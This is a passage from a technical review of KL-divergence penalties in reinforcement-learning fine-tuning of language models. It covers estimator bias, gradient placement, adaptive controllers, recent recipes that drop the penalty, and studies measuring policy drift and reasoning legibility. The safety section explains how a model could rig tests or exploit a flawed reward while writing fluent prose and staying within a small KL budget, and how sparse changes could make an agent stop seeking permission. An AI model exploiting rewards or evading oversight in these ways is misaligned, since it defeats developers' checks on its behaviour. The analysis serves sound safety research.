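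In the one-state example, where π_b = (0.9, 0.1) and π = (0.5, 0.5), r is 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second.

| Estimator | First action | Second action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 1.099 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.561 |
| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.299 |

Here k2 is 44% too high on average, while k3 has the right average and about a quarter of k1's standard deviation. But k3 can be noisier than k1, because r has no upper limit. For example, if the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and π_b gives it 0.5, then k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493.

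The averages are correct only if the tokens come from the policy being scored. On tokens from any other source, the average of k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction, according to the documentation for PyTorch's `torchrl.objectives.llm.k3_kl_token_estimate`. Many training systems don't meet this condition because they reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy.

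According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used k1 to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and DeepSeek used k3 for DeepSeekMath. k3 is usually the better choice for monitoring the divergence. But training also has to reduce the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can still change the policy in the wrong direction.

### In the reward or in the loss

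A training program can subtract β times the estimate from the reward, where the penalty weight β plays the same role as λ. It then treats the estimate as a fixed number, and the policy-gradient algorithm makes heavily penalised responses less likely. The program can instead add β times the estimate to the loss, the function that training minimises, and differentiate the estimate.

Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* why the second approach often fails. A change to the policy affects the divergence by changing the log-ratio of each token and by changing which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it captures only the change in their log-ratios. For k1, that part of the gradient is the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to training and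 does not keep the policy near π_b.

Putting an estimate in the reward captures only the part of the gradient that comes from changing which tokens the policy samples. This is the entire gradient for k1 but not for k3, because the other part, which comes from the change in the estimate itself, averages to zero only for k1 of the two.

The next table shows each method's average slope in the one-state example as the second action becomes more likely. A positive slope makes training reduce that action's probability, which moves the policy back towards π_b.

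| Estimator and placement | Slope when π = (0.5, 0.5) | Slope when π = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| True KL(π‖π_b) | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| k3 in the loss | 1.60 | 4.38 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.60 | −0.79 |

k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct. When k3 is used as a penalty in the reward, the resulting gradient has the wrong sign once the policy takes the second action more than about 73% of the time. At 80%, k3 is 2.00 for the first action and 1.20 for the second. The first action therefore gets the larger penalty, even though π_b prefers it and the policy takes it only 20% of the time, so training pushes the policy further from π_b.

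Putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_b‖π). Tang and Munos show that training then converges to a different policy. In the one-state example with β = 0.5, that policy takes the second action 58.5% of the time instead of 45.1%.

The difference is greatest for tokens that π_b almost never produces. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of one half and π_b gives it one in a million. When the policy samples this token, k1 in the reward pushes its probability down with a weight of log(1/r), or 13.1. With k3 in the loss, the weight is 1 − r, which is about 1 and would stay there even if the token were a billion times rarer under π_b. For a single choice, a limit of 1 nat on KL(π_b‖π) would let an action that π_b never takes reach a probability of 0.63, while the same limit on KL(π‖π_b) would keep a one-in-a-million action below 0.095. Putting k3 in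 the loss therefore removes most of the protection against rare actions that made KL(π‖π_b) attractive for safety.

Tang and Munos found this mistake in open-source projects, including the TRL and Open Instruct libraries, and in the pseudocode for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

They also describe an error that affects the whole sequence. Each token affects what the policy writes next, and therefore the log-ratios of later tokens. A loss that adds up separate per-token terms omits this effect, even if each term has the right gradient for its own token. The full gradient weights ∇ log π for each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Without this sum, training doesn't penalise an early token for leading into a passage where the policy is far from π_b.

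Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using k3 in the loss gave almost the same trade-off between reward and divergence as using the correct gradient. They attribute this to the policy staying close to its starting point, where the forward and reverse KL divergences are nearly equal. In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress, the correct per-token gradient did better, and the full-sequence gradient did best.

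*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of DeepSeek's open models, describes a correction that multiplies k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. Differentiating this product captures both effects, because the ratio changes as the token becomes more or less likely. The report says the correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. For these tokens, the uncorrected weight, 1 − r, is a large negative number, such as −499 in the earlier example with probabilities 0.001 and 0.5.

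### The effect on training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests k1 and k3 in both positions. Its main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The models generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each problem. The experiments used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
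|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No, averages zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | No, reversed divergence per token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 0.3 and 1 according to the paper's text, though a figure caption gives 0.1 and 1. Where Qwen's training remained stable, it did about as well as with no penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages zero. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every weight. The paper suggests that noise from the k1 term destabilises training.

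The two stable configurations were then tested on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology, which training had not covered. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. The average relative improvement was 6.2% in mathematics and 19.1% in the sciences for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama. Higher values of β lowered the scores of both configurations.

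A third way to get the correct gradient is to put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. With Qwen at β = 0.1, every configuration with the correct gradient beat using k3 only in the loss. k1 in the reward did best in mathematics, and k3 in both the reward and the loss did best in the sciences.

These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β restrains the policy by different amounts depending on the estimator. Some of the advantage of putting k1 in the reward may therefore come from a difference in how strongly the policy is restrained, especially since the scores were sensitive to β. Plotting reward against measured divergence, as Tang and Munos did, avoids this problem. The researchers also compared the two configurations' entropy and reversed divergence, and concluded that neither explained the difference in scores.

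Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy in parallel, so each update uses somewhat outdated responses. The paper tested this setup with two Qwen models and a β of 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty. Using k1 in the reward and using k3 in the loss each stabilised it, even though neither gives an exactly correct gradient on outdated responses. The other two configurations did not stabilise training.

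All these experiments reward correct answers to questions with known solutions. They are good evidence of which implementations train well, but they do not test whether the penalty prevents a model from exploiting a flawed reward.

### Steering towards a target

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio of the whole response from the reward, which is the correct place to use k1. They argued that this penalty keeps the policy random, keeps it in the region where the learned reward is valid, and keeps the text coherent and on topic. The third reason mattered because human judges rated only the style of the continuation.

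They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up with very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training. The error is

e = (measured KL − target) / target,

clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2, and the update is

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e).

One experiment had a target of 8 nats per continuation. If the measured divergence is 8.4 nats, e is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 9.6 nats or more, β rises by 2%, the maximum under clipping. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates, however large the divergence is.

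This controller closely resembles the dual update of λ, but it multiplies the weight by a factor instead of adding a term to it. In the one-state example, with a target of 0.3 nats per step (a discounted total of 3 nats), both rules have an equilibrium at a weight of 0.566. Both also have the weakness that the policy can change faster than the weight.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a model trained with PPO under adaptive control (initial β = 0.05) moved so far from its starting point that the penalty came to dominate, and its reward fell midway through training. Without any control, the model ended with a higher reward but also a much larger divergence.

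*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used TRL's adaptive controller and discarded any run whose final divergence exceeded 20. In the researchers' experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Most current libraries don't use a controller. Lambert's lecture traces the controller's code from the 2019 original to TRL and Open Instruct. TRL's developers have since deleted their version, and Open Instruct now uses a constant β of 0.05 in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL settings that put k1 in the reward, and notes that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL term.

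### What recent recipes do

DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, R1, used GRPO with k3 in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the corrected estimator but varies the penalty's strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none can give better results in areas such as mathematics.

Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. ProRL, a 2025 method, periodically replaces the reference with a more recent copy of the policy so that the penalty does not hold back progress in a long training run. *A Comedy of Estimators* mentions earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. As with the moving reference in simulated robots, the policy's total distance from the original model can keep growing.

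Many recipes have dropped the KL term. In *Q&A 3* of the same course, Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork-OR1, which all trained reasoning models in 2025 with β = 0. DAPO, another 2025 recipe, removed the penalty so that the model could explore more freely in long chains of reasoning. Training without a reference model also saves memory. In 2026 the GLM-5 team removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement", and the report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 does not mention a KL term in its training objective.

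Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe.

The main argument for dropping the penalty is that these models train on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct. Lambert agrees that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned model of human preferences. The argument is strong for a mathematics problem with a known answer but weaker for an agent that writes software, because passing the available tests is itself a proxy for working code.

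Another reason, according to Lambert, is stability. Agents now take dozens of turns, training systems use outdated or partly finished responses, and the software that generates text can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability was absent below five turns and grew beyond ten. The urgent problem for developers is therefore the gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data, and their newer methods limit that gap. For example, *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies k3 to the current and previous policies and ignores a token's update once the value passes a threshold. This creates a trust region around the previous policy rather than limiting the distance from where training began.

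### Penalties, targets and enforced limits

Papers on language models often call all of these methods "KL constraints", including the fixed penalty of Ziegler and colleagues. But a fixed penalty lets the policy diverge as far as the reward makes worthwhile. Methods with a target adjust the penalty's weight until the measured divergence is close to the target, which may happen late in training or not at all. An enforced limit would reject any update, or any finished model, whose divergence exceeded B.

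A fixed weight β can make the penalty very small compared with the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is k1 in the reward, and some trick would raise the policy's success rate from 0 to 100%. If π_b uses the trick with probability p, a policy that always uses it incurs a penalty of β log(1/p). The penalty outweighs the gain only if p is below e^(−1/β). At β = 0.05, this threshold is about one in 485 million. At 0.005, the weight in the experiments with outdated responses, it is about one in 10^87, so the penalty would not outweigh the gain from any trick that π_b could plausibly produce.

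None of the large training runs described above enforces a limit on divergence from a fixed reference model, and no other published large run is known to do so. The nearest examples are experiments. Cohen and colleagues built a budget of 10 or 20 nats into the network that played the teacher. The style-control researchers enforced their cut-off of 20 nats only by discarding finished runs that exceeded it. Even a strict limit of 20 nats would allow any behaviour that π_b shows more than once in about 485 million responses.

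A developer could measure the divergence before releasing a model by sampling responses from the policy. If the log-ratio of a whole response is normally distributed under the policy, its variance must be twice its mean, because the average of π_b/π is 1. At a true divergence of 10 nats, the standard deviation is then about 4.5 nats, and 1,000 responses would give a standard error of 0.14 nats. Rare responses with extreme log-ratios would make the estimate less reliable, and the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt in the sample. Choosing a limit is harder than measuring the divergence, because a limit tight enough to support a safety argument might also block much of what the model is supposed to learn.

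### How much safety rests on the penalty

The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* notes that game-playing agents in the 2010s often found bizarre strategies that scored well but defeated the purpose of the task. It compares these agents to a wish-granting machine that blows up a burning building when told to get someone's mother out of it. Language models seem to find such strategies much less often, and the post asks whether the training objective is part of the reason.

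The post reviews reinforcement-learning methods from 1992 to 2024 and finds a trend towards smaller changes in the policy's action probabilities. Under such methods, a model that has learned to carry people out through the front door should not suddenly try explosives, even if it predicts a high reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. The post says that the risk is lower but not zero, and that these methods limit changes in actions, whereas designers want small changes in outcomes.

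Most of the methods it lists, however, limit each update relative to the previous policy, so they do not keep the policy near a known good model. The only penalty the post describes as relative to a separate reference model is the one in GRPO. (It also says that direct preference optimization compares the policy with its state just before each update, but the reference in that method is normally a fixed model.)

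One reply argues that the KL term works mainly at the level of sentences. It stops the model from producing gibberish but does little to regulate long-term plans, so a model can still exploit its reward and explain the decision in fluent prose.

The mathematics mostly supports this reply. The log-ratio of a whole response covers plans as well as wording, but a bad plan can add little to it. If π_b would decide to rig a test once in 1,000 attempts and then write fluently about it, a policy that always does the same has a log-ratio of only 6.9 nats. Gibberish has a high log-ratio because nearly every token in it is unlikely under π_b. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues followed a bad plan with a low log-ratio.

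A KL penalty against the original model with a small β is weaker than quantilization, because a quantilizer caps how much more likely any output can become and the penalty has no useful cap. A commenter in a separate discussion is more optimistic, equating the two and saying that developers adopted quantilization by accident because text degenerated without the penalty. The commenter also warns that developers who adopted the penalty for practical reasons may drop it for similar reasons, or apply it only relative to the previous stage of training, and developers have since done both.

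The original post also asks what the early signs would be that the trend towards unsurprising behaviour was breaking. Judging by the 2025 and 2026 recipes, developers still limit the size of each update, but many no longer compare the policy with a fixed model, and the safety argument depends on that comparison.

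## Experiments measuring how far language models drift

A language model trained without a KL term ends up some distance from the base model, and one trained with a KL term may end up further away than its developers expected. Several studies have measured this distance or something related to it. Their results bear on whether a penalty or constraint kept the model close, and whether a model that stayed close kept the qualities its developers wanted.

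### Closeness as the objective

Most constrained methods maximise reward under a limit on divergence. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also tries the reverse, minimising divergence from the starting model while constraining the reward. It builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to study how optimising a proxy too far lowers the gold score. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the proxy reward at which the true score starts to fall.

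The researchers used two rewards to train GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One, METEOR, measures how well the words and phrasing match the reply a human gave. The other checks whether the model's reply has the same intent as the human's, such as asking or informing. The true score was an average of six other measures of text overlap and diversity, picked so that pushing either reward too far would lower it. The experiment therefore shows how to handle over-optimisation but not how common it is.

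To find the proxy points, they trained ten models, each on either the METEOR or the intent reward, with no KL term. They then fitted a surface to the true scores and took its highest point, which gave targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Finally, they compared several ways of using these targets.

| Method | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | Maximise weighted rewards | None |
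| PPO | Maximise weighted rewards | KL at most a limit |
| PPO-SAT | None | Each reward equal to its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise weighted rewards | Each reward at most its proxy point, KL at most a limit |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL | Each reward equal to its proxy point |

The two methods that minimise the KL divergence, ξ-PPO and μ-PPO, had the best true scores. ξ-PPO scored slightly higher, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point with μ-PPO. All-PPO satisfied its reward constraints but scored lower, which the researchers attribute to unstable optimisation. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. The comparison with PPO was fair because its reward weights were the best from ten tuning runs.

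Moskovitz and colleagues show that their methods controlled the rewards. Their main results don't include the final divergences, so it is unclear how close the policies stayed to GPT-2. Neither μ-PPO nor ξ-PPO limits the divergence, so a policy can move far from GPT-2 if that is the only way to reach the reward target.

The reward targets here share a weakness with the performance floor that Ho and colleagues used for game agents, where a high enough floor on a flawed reward can force a policy to exploit the flaw. The targets are safe only because the researchers set them where the true score peaks. When they raised the targets by 10%, the KL objective had little effect on training, and the rewards rose past the point where they were useful. Lowering the targets by 10% also reduced the final score. A later version searches for the targets during a single run, which saves computation but still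 requires regular access to the true score.

### Closeness to the reward model's data

A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, but the starting policy may write rather different text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, therefore keep the policy near the reward model's data. They call a next-token model of that data the "behavior policy". This report calls it the data model, β, to avoid confusion with the behaviour model π_b, which is the starting policy.

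Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), counts a token as unsupported if β gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less. Training assigns a very low value (−15 in the experiments) to any point reached through an unsupported token. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. The researchers prove that in an idealised version, where unsupported means a probability of exactly zero, the policy improves at every step until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

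This penalty is very different from the log-ratio cost. If a policy always chose a token to which β gives a probability of 0.0002, the log-ratio cost would be 8.5 nats, but BSPO's penalty would be zero. Twenty such tokens in a row would add up to 170 nats and still count as supported, so the rule can allow very unlikely responses even though it excludes very unlikely tokens.

The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 examples, then trained proxy reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on them. Each proxy also produced β through a second output. The policy started as Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. The researchers compared their method against PPO with and without a KL penalty, two ways of combining four reward models, and ξ-PPO with a proxy point from earlier runs.

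With all three proxies, BSPO reached the highest gold score and did not decline late in training, while most of the alternatives over-optimised. ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. This implementation of ξ-PPO differed from the original in using a single learned reward model and in how it bounded the multiplier, which may explain some of the instability.

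The KL penalty worked only near the starting model. BSPO's gold score kept improving at divergences where the gold scores of runs with a KL penalty had already begun to decline. This is good evidence that the direction of movement matters at a given distance from the starting model. However, BSPO's pseudocode also includes an ordinary KL penalty, so the method supplements that penalty.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether unsupported tokens cause the reward errors. They paired responses from PPO training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher. In three runs, the two models agreed on 72–76% of pairs with supported responses and 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As over-optimisation set in, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply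 under the other methods and stayed low under BSPO.

Selection for high proxy scores may explain part of the accuracy gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and training had also selected the later responses for high proxy scores. That selection would make the proxy less accurate on later responses even if they resembled its training data.

A separate test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against the starting model.

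| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This is evidence for the main result, but the test left out both the KL penalty and ξ-PPO. Support is also a weak basis for safety, because a preference dataset includes the responses that judges rejected, so a harmful response can be fully supported. BSPO then depends on the reward model to rank it low.

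### Staying close without a penalty

Many recent recipes have no KL term. Their policies may still stay fairly close to the starting model, because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. They then measured forgetting, the loss of performance on unrelated tasks. For the language models, these tasks were six standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

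They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and retaining old ones. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the models learned the new one. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and the difference was largest in mathematics. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did not improve the trade-off for supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

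The researchers found that KL(π_b‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting under both methods. They tested this most thoroughly on a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy at recognising clothes, which the network had learned earlier. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained (R²).

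| Predictor, small network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_b‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π_b) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

For the language models, R² with KL(π_b‖π) was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation, over a quarter of the total, to noise in the estimates. The small difference between 0.96 and 0.93 gives little reason to think that the order of the models in the KL divergence matters much for this purpose, at least in a task with ten possible labels.

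An experiment on the small network supports the view that drift causes forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the correct labels that would keep it closest to its starting point, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The trade-off depended on the distribution the network learned rather than the algorithm used to train it.

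As printed, the formula for the closest labels minimises KL(π_b‖q) over distributions q that give wrong labels zero probability. This divergence is always infinite, because the starting network π_b gives every wrong label some probability. Dropping the infinite terms gives a sensible q, which keeps π_b's probabilities for the correct labels and rescales them to sum to 1. The same q minimises KL(q‖π_b) under the same constraint.

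### Why training on its own outputs keeps a model close

Two differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could explain the result. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while one that used both correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on its own outputs therefore kept the model close to the starting model.

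Their theory explains why the divergence can be small. If π_b answers correctly with probability p, the closest policy that always answers correctly is π_b with the wrong answers removed. Its divergence from π_b, KL(π‖π_b), is log(1/p), which is only 1.6 nats for a problem that π_b solves one time in five. A supervised dataset might instead teach a correct solution in a style so unusual for π_b that it would produce that solution once in a billion attempts. A policy that always writes that solution has a log-ratio of 20.7 nats.

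Shenfeld and colleagues go further and prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy. However, the proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly, which plain gradient steps on a softmax do not do. Suppose π_b gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.4. The closest perfect policy keeps the two correct answers in a ratio of two to one and has a divergence of 0.51 nats from π_b. Gradient ascent raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so the likelier one's share grows. With enough training it takes all the probability, and the divergence is 0.92 nats. The policy is then still close to π_b but has lost some of its variety.

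A policy can stay close to π_b with no explicit cost, but only when π_b already succeeds fairly often and the reward doesn't favour more unusual behaviour. Nothing enforces this. If the reward counts a rigged test as success, training on the model's own outputs can make occasional rigging routine while the divergence stays small. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers and successful actions, and measured forgetting on capability benchmarks. Their experiments show that closeness preserves skills, but did not test whether it preserves honesty or refusals of dangerous requests.

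### A few tokens change sharply

An average divergence doesn't show where in a response the policy has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position in the trained model's responses to competition mathematics problems. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B. Of the two main trained versions, one used DAPO, which has no KL term, and the other used SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe.

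The study measures change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint. It treats the two models symmetrically and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions with DAPO and over 98% with SimpleRL. On average, changes were largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, which agrees with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, although the two studies measure different things. DAPO's result also confirms that a model can stay nearly the same at most of its tokens without a KL penalty.

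The few changed positions account for most of the improvement. The team generated text with the base model but switched to the trained model for one token whenever the two models' distributions differed enough. It also generated text with the trained model and switched to the base model in the same way. The table shows how many tokens per response the team had to replace on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, counting only replacements that changed the token.

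| Text mostly from | Tokens replaced from | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token was decisive. Many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. At changed positions, the trained model's preferred token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The method needs the trained model to identify the positions and supply the tokens, so these results do not show that a person could fix the base model by editing 38 words.

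This pattern matches the earlier calculation that a policy can copy π_b almost everywhere and use its whole divergence budget at a few points. The average divergence per token can look negligible even though changes at a few dozen positions accounted for the gap between SimpleRL's accuracy and the base model's. These changes improved the model's performance at mathematics, but equally sparse changes could make an agent stop asking for permission.

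The team also trained a smaller model with two settings of DAPO's upper clip, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. The tighter setting concentrated the changes further, leaving more positions unchanged but making the largest changes larger. A developer who tightens the clip to limit a model's drift may therefore reduce the number of changes but not their size.

### Drift away from human language

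Developers may also want a model's reasoning to stay readable, so that people or other models can monitor it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P_human(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ),

where each distribution covers the whole chain of reasoning and the final answer. P_human is the distribution of human language. Nobody can compute it, so the definition serves mainly for proofs.

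Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training can raise the reward while language drift grows without limit. In supervised fine-tuning, drift always has a finite limit. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers cannot both fully maximise reward and keep drift bounded.

These results depend heavily on the order of the two distributions. Suppose human writers start 1% of their solutions with a certain phrase and the policy stops using it. As the policy's probability of that phrase approaches zero, drift goes to infinity, even if everything the policy writes is ordinary English. If the policy instead writes gibberish in 10% of its responses and matches the human writers' distribution in the rest, drift is only 0.105 nats. Drift in this sense is therefore not a reliable measure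 of whether reasoning is readable.

The bound for supervised fine-tuning is also weaker than it sounds, because it grows with a factor M that could be extremely large for long texts. M is the largest factor by which any text is more likely in human language than in the fine-tuning data, and it is finite under the paper's assumptions. Training never increases the average of −log π over the fine-tuning data, so the same average over human language is at most M times the average over the fine-tuning data before training. Drift is smaller still, because its definition subtracts the entropy of human language.

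The trade-off between reward and divergence can be very mild. Suppose human solutions to a problem are correct with probability h, and a policy reweights them so that it is correct with probability q. The policy still uses human reasoning, but correct solutions are more common. The table gives the divergence in both directions.

| h | q | KL(P_human‖π), nats | KL(π‖P_human), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
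| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 13.6 |

Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, drift grows without limit only over the last fraction of a percent before perfect accuracy. In the first case, a drift limit of 1.6 nats would still allow 99% accuracy. They acknowledge that they have not shown how steep the trade-off is in practice. With the order used in the log-ratio cost, perfect accuracy has a finite divergence of log(1/h), so a loose enough limit allows the maximum reward and the third theorem fails.

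### Measuring whether reasoning is readable

The experiments measure how legible a model's reasoning is, rather than divergence. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning for each. Three other small models then read part of a solution, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. Reasoning scored as more legible when they guessed the trained model's answer more often, whether or not that answer was correct.

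The last column below summarises the difference in legibility across solutions cut off at different points. Negative values mean the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

| Base model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
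| Gemma 3, 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Comparing versions with similar accuracy barely changed these results. Sullivan and Koller attribute the contrast to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem and then went on to make up another, which spoiled its final answer. Counting first answers as well raises its initial accuracy to about 61%, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more of the task itself. This fits the log(1/p) calculation, in which a policy has to move further when its starting model rarely succeeds.

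Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were also worse at following each other's reasoning than supervised models were. Each run seems to have produced its own patterns of reasoning, so a second model trained on the same task may not be a good monitor for the first. The result was the opposite for Qwen.

Three models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule about new tasks. The comparison also favours supervised fine-tuning, which used written solutions to these problems as training data. The results don't show whether reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to read or only failed to make it as orderly as those solutions. Sullivan and Koller did not test their third theorem, so the experiments don't show that a limit on drift would reduce accuracy.

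### Which comparisons are valid

The studies use words such as "close", "drift" and "KL" for different quantities.

| Study | Measure | Compared with | Text | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | KL(π‖π_b), as an objective or a limit | Starting model | Policy's replies in everyday conversations | Token costs, discounted when summed |
| Dai and colleagues | Number of unsupported tokens | Reward model's data | Policy's responses to instructions | Tokens per response |
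| Shenfeld and colleagues | KL(π_b‖π) | Starting model | Prompts from the new task | One label, or a response |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Base model | Policy's solutions to mathematics problems | Token |
| Sullivan and Koller | KL(P_human‖π) in theory, legibility in practice | Human language | Mathematics problems | Whole response |

Comparisons within a study are mostly sound because the researchers applied the same measure to every method, but numbers from different studies usually aren't comparable. A small KL(π_b‖π), the quantity that predicted forgetting, does not imply a small log-ratio cost. The expected log-ratio cost under π is KL(π‖π_b), which penalises new actions much more heavily.

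A developer also cannot convert the share of unchanged tokens into a log-ratio in nats. If a policy always picks a token that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 100, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 nats and the log-ratio is 4.6. If the base model's probability is 1 in a million, the divergence rises only to 0.69, while the log-ratio triples to 13.8. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is useful for finding changed tokens, but because it is bounded, it is a poor measure of how unlikely the new choices were under the base model.

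Per-token values and response totals are just as easy to confuse. The PPO target of 0.5 in the experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues appears from the paper's formula to be per token. Over a 256-token response, it would allow a total of 128 nats, more than six times the budget under which the teacher trained by Cohen and colleagues learned to send empty messages.

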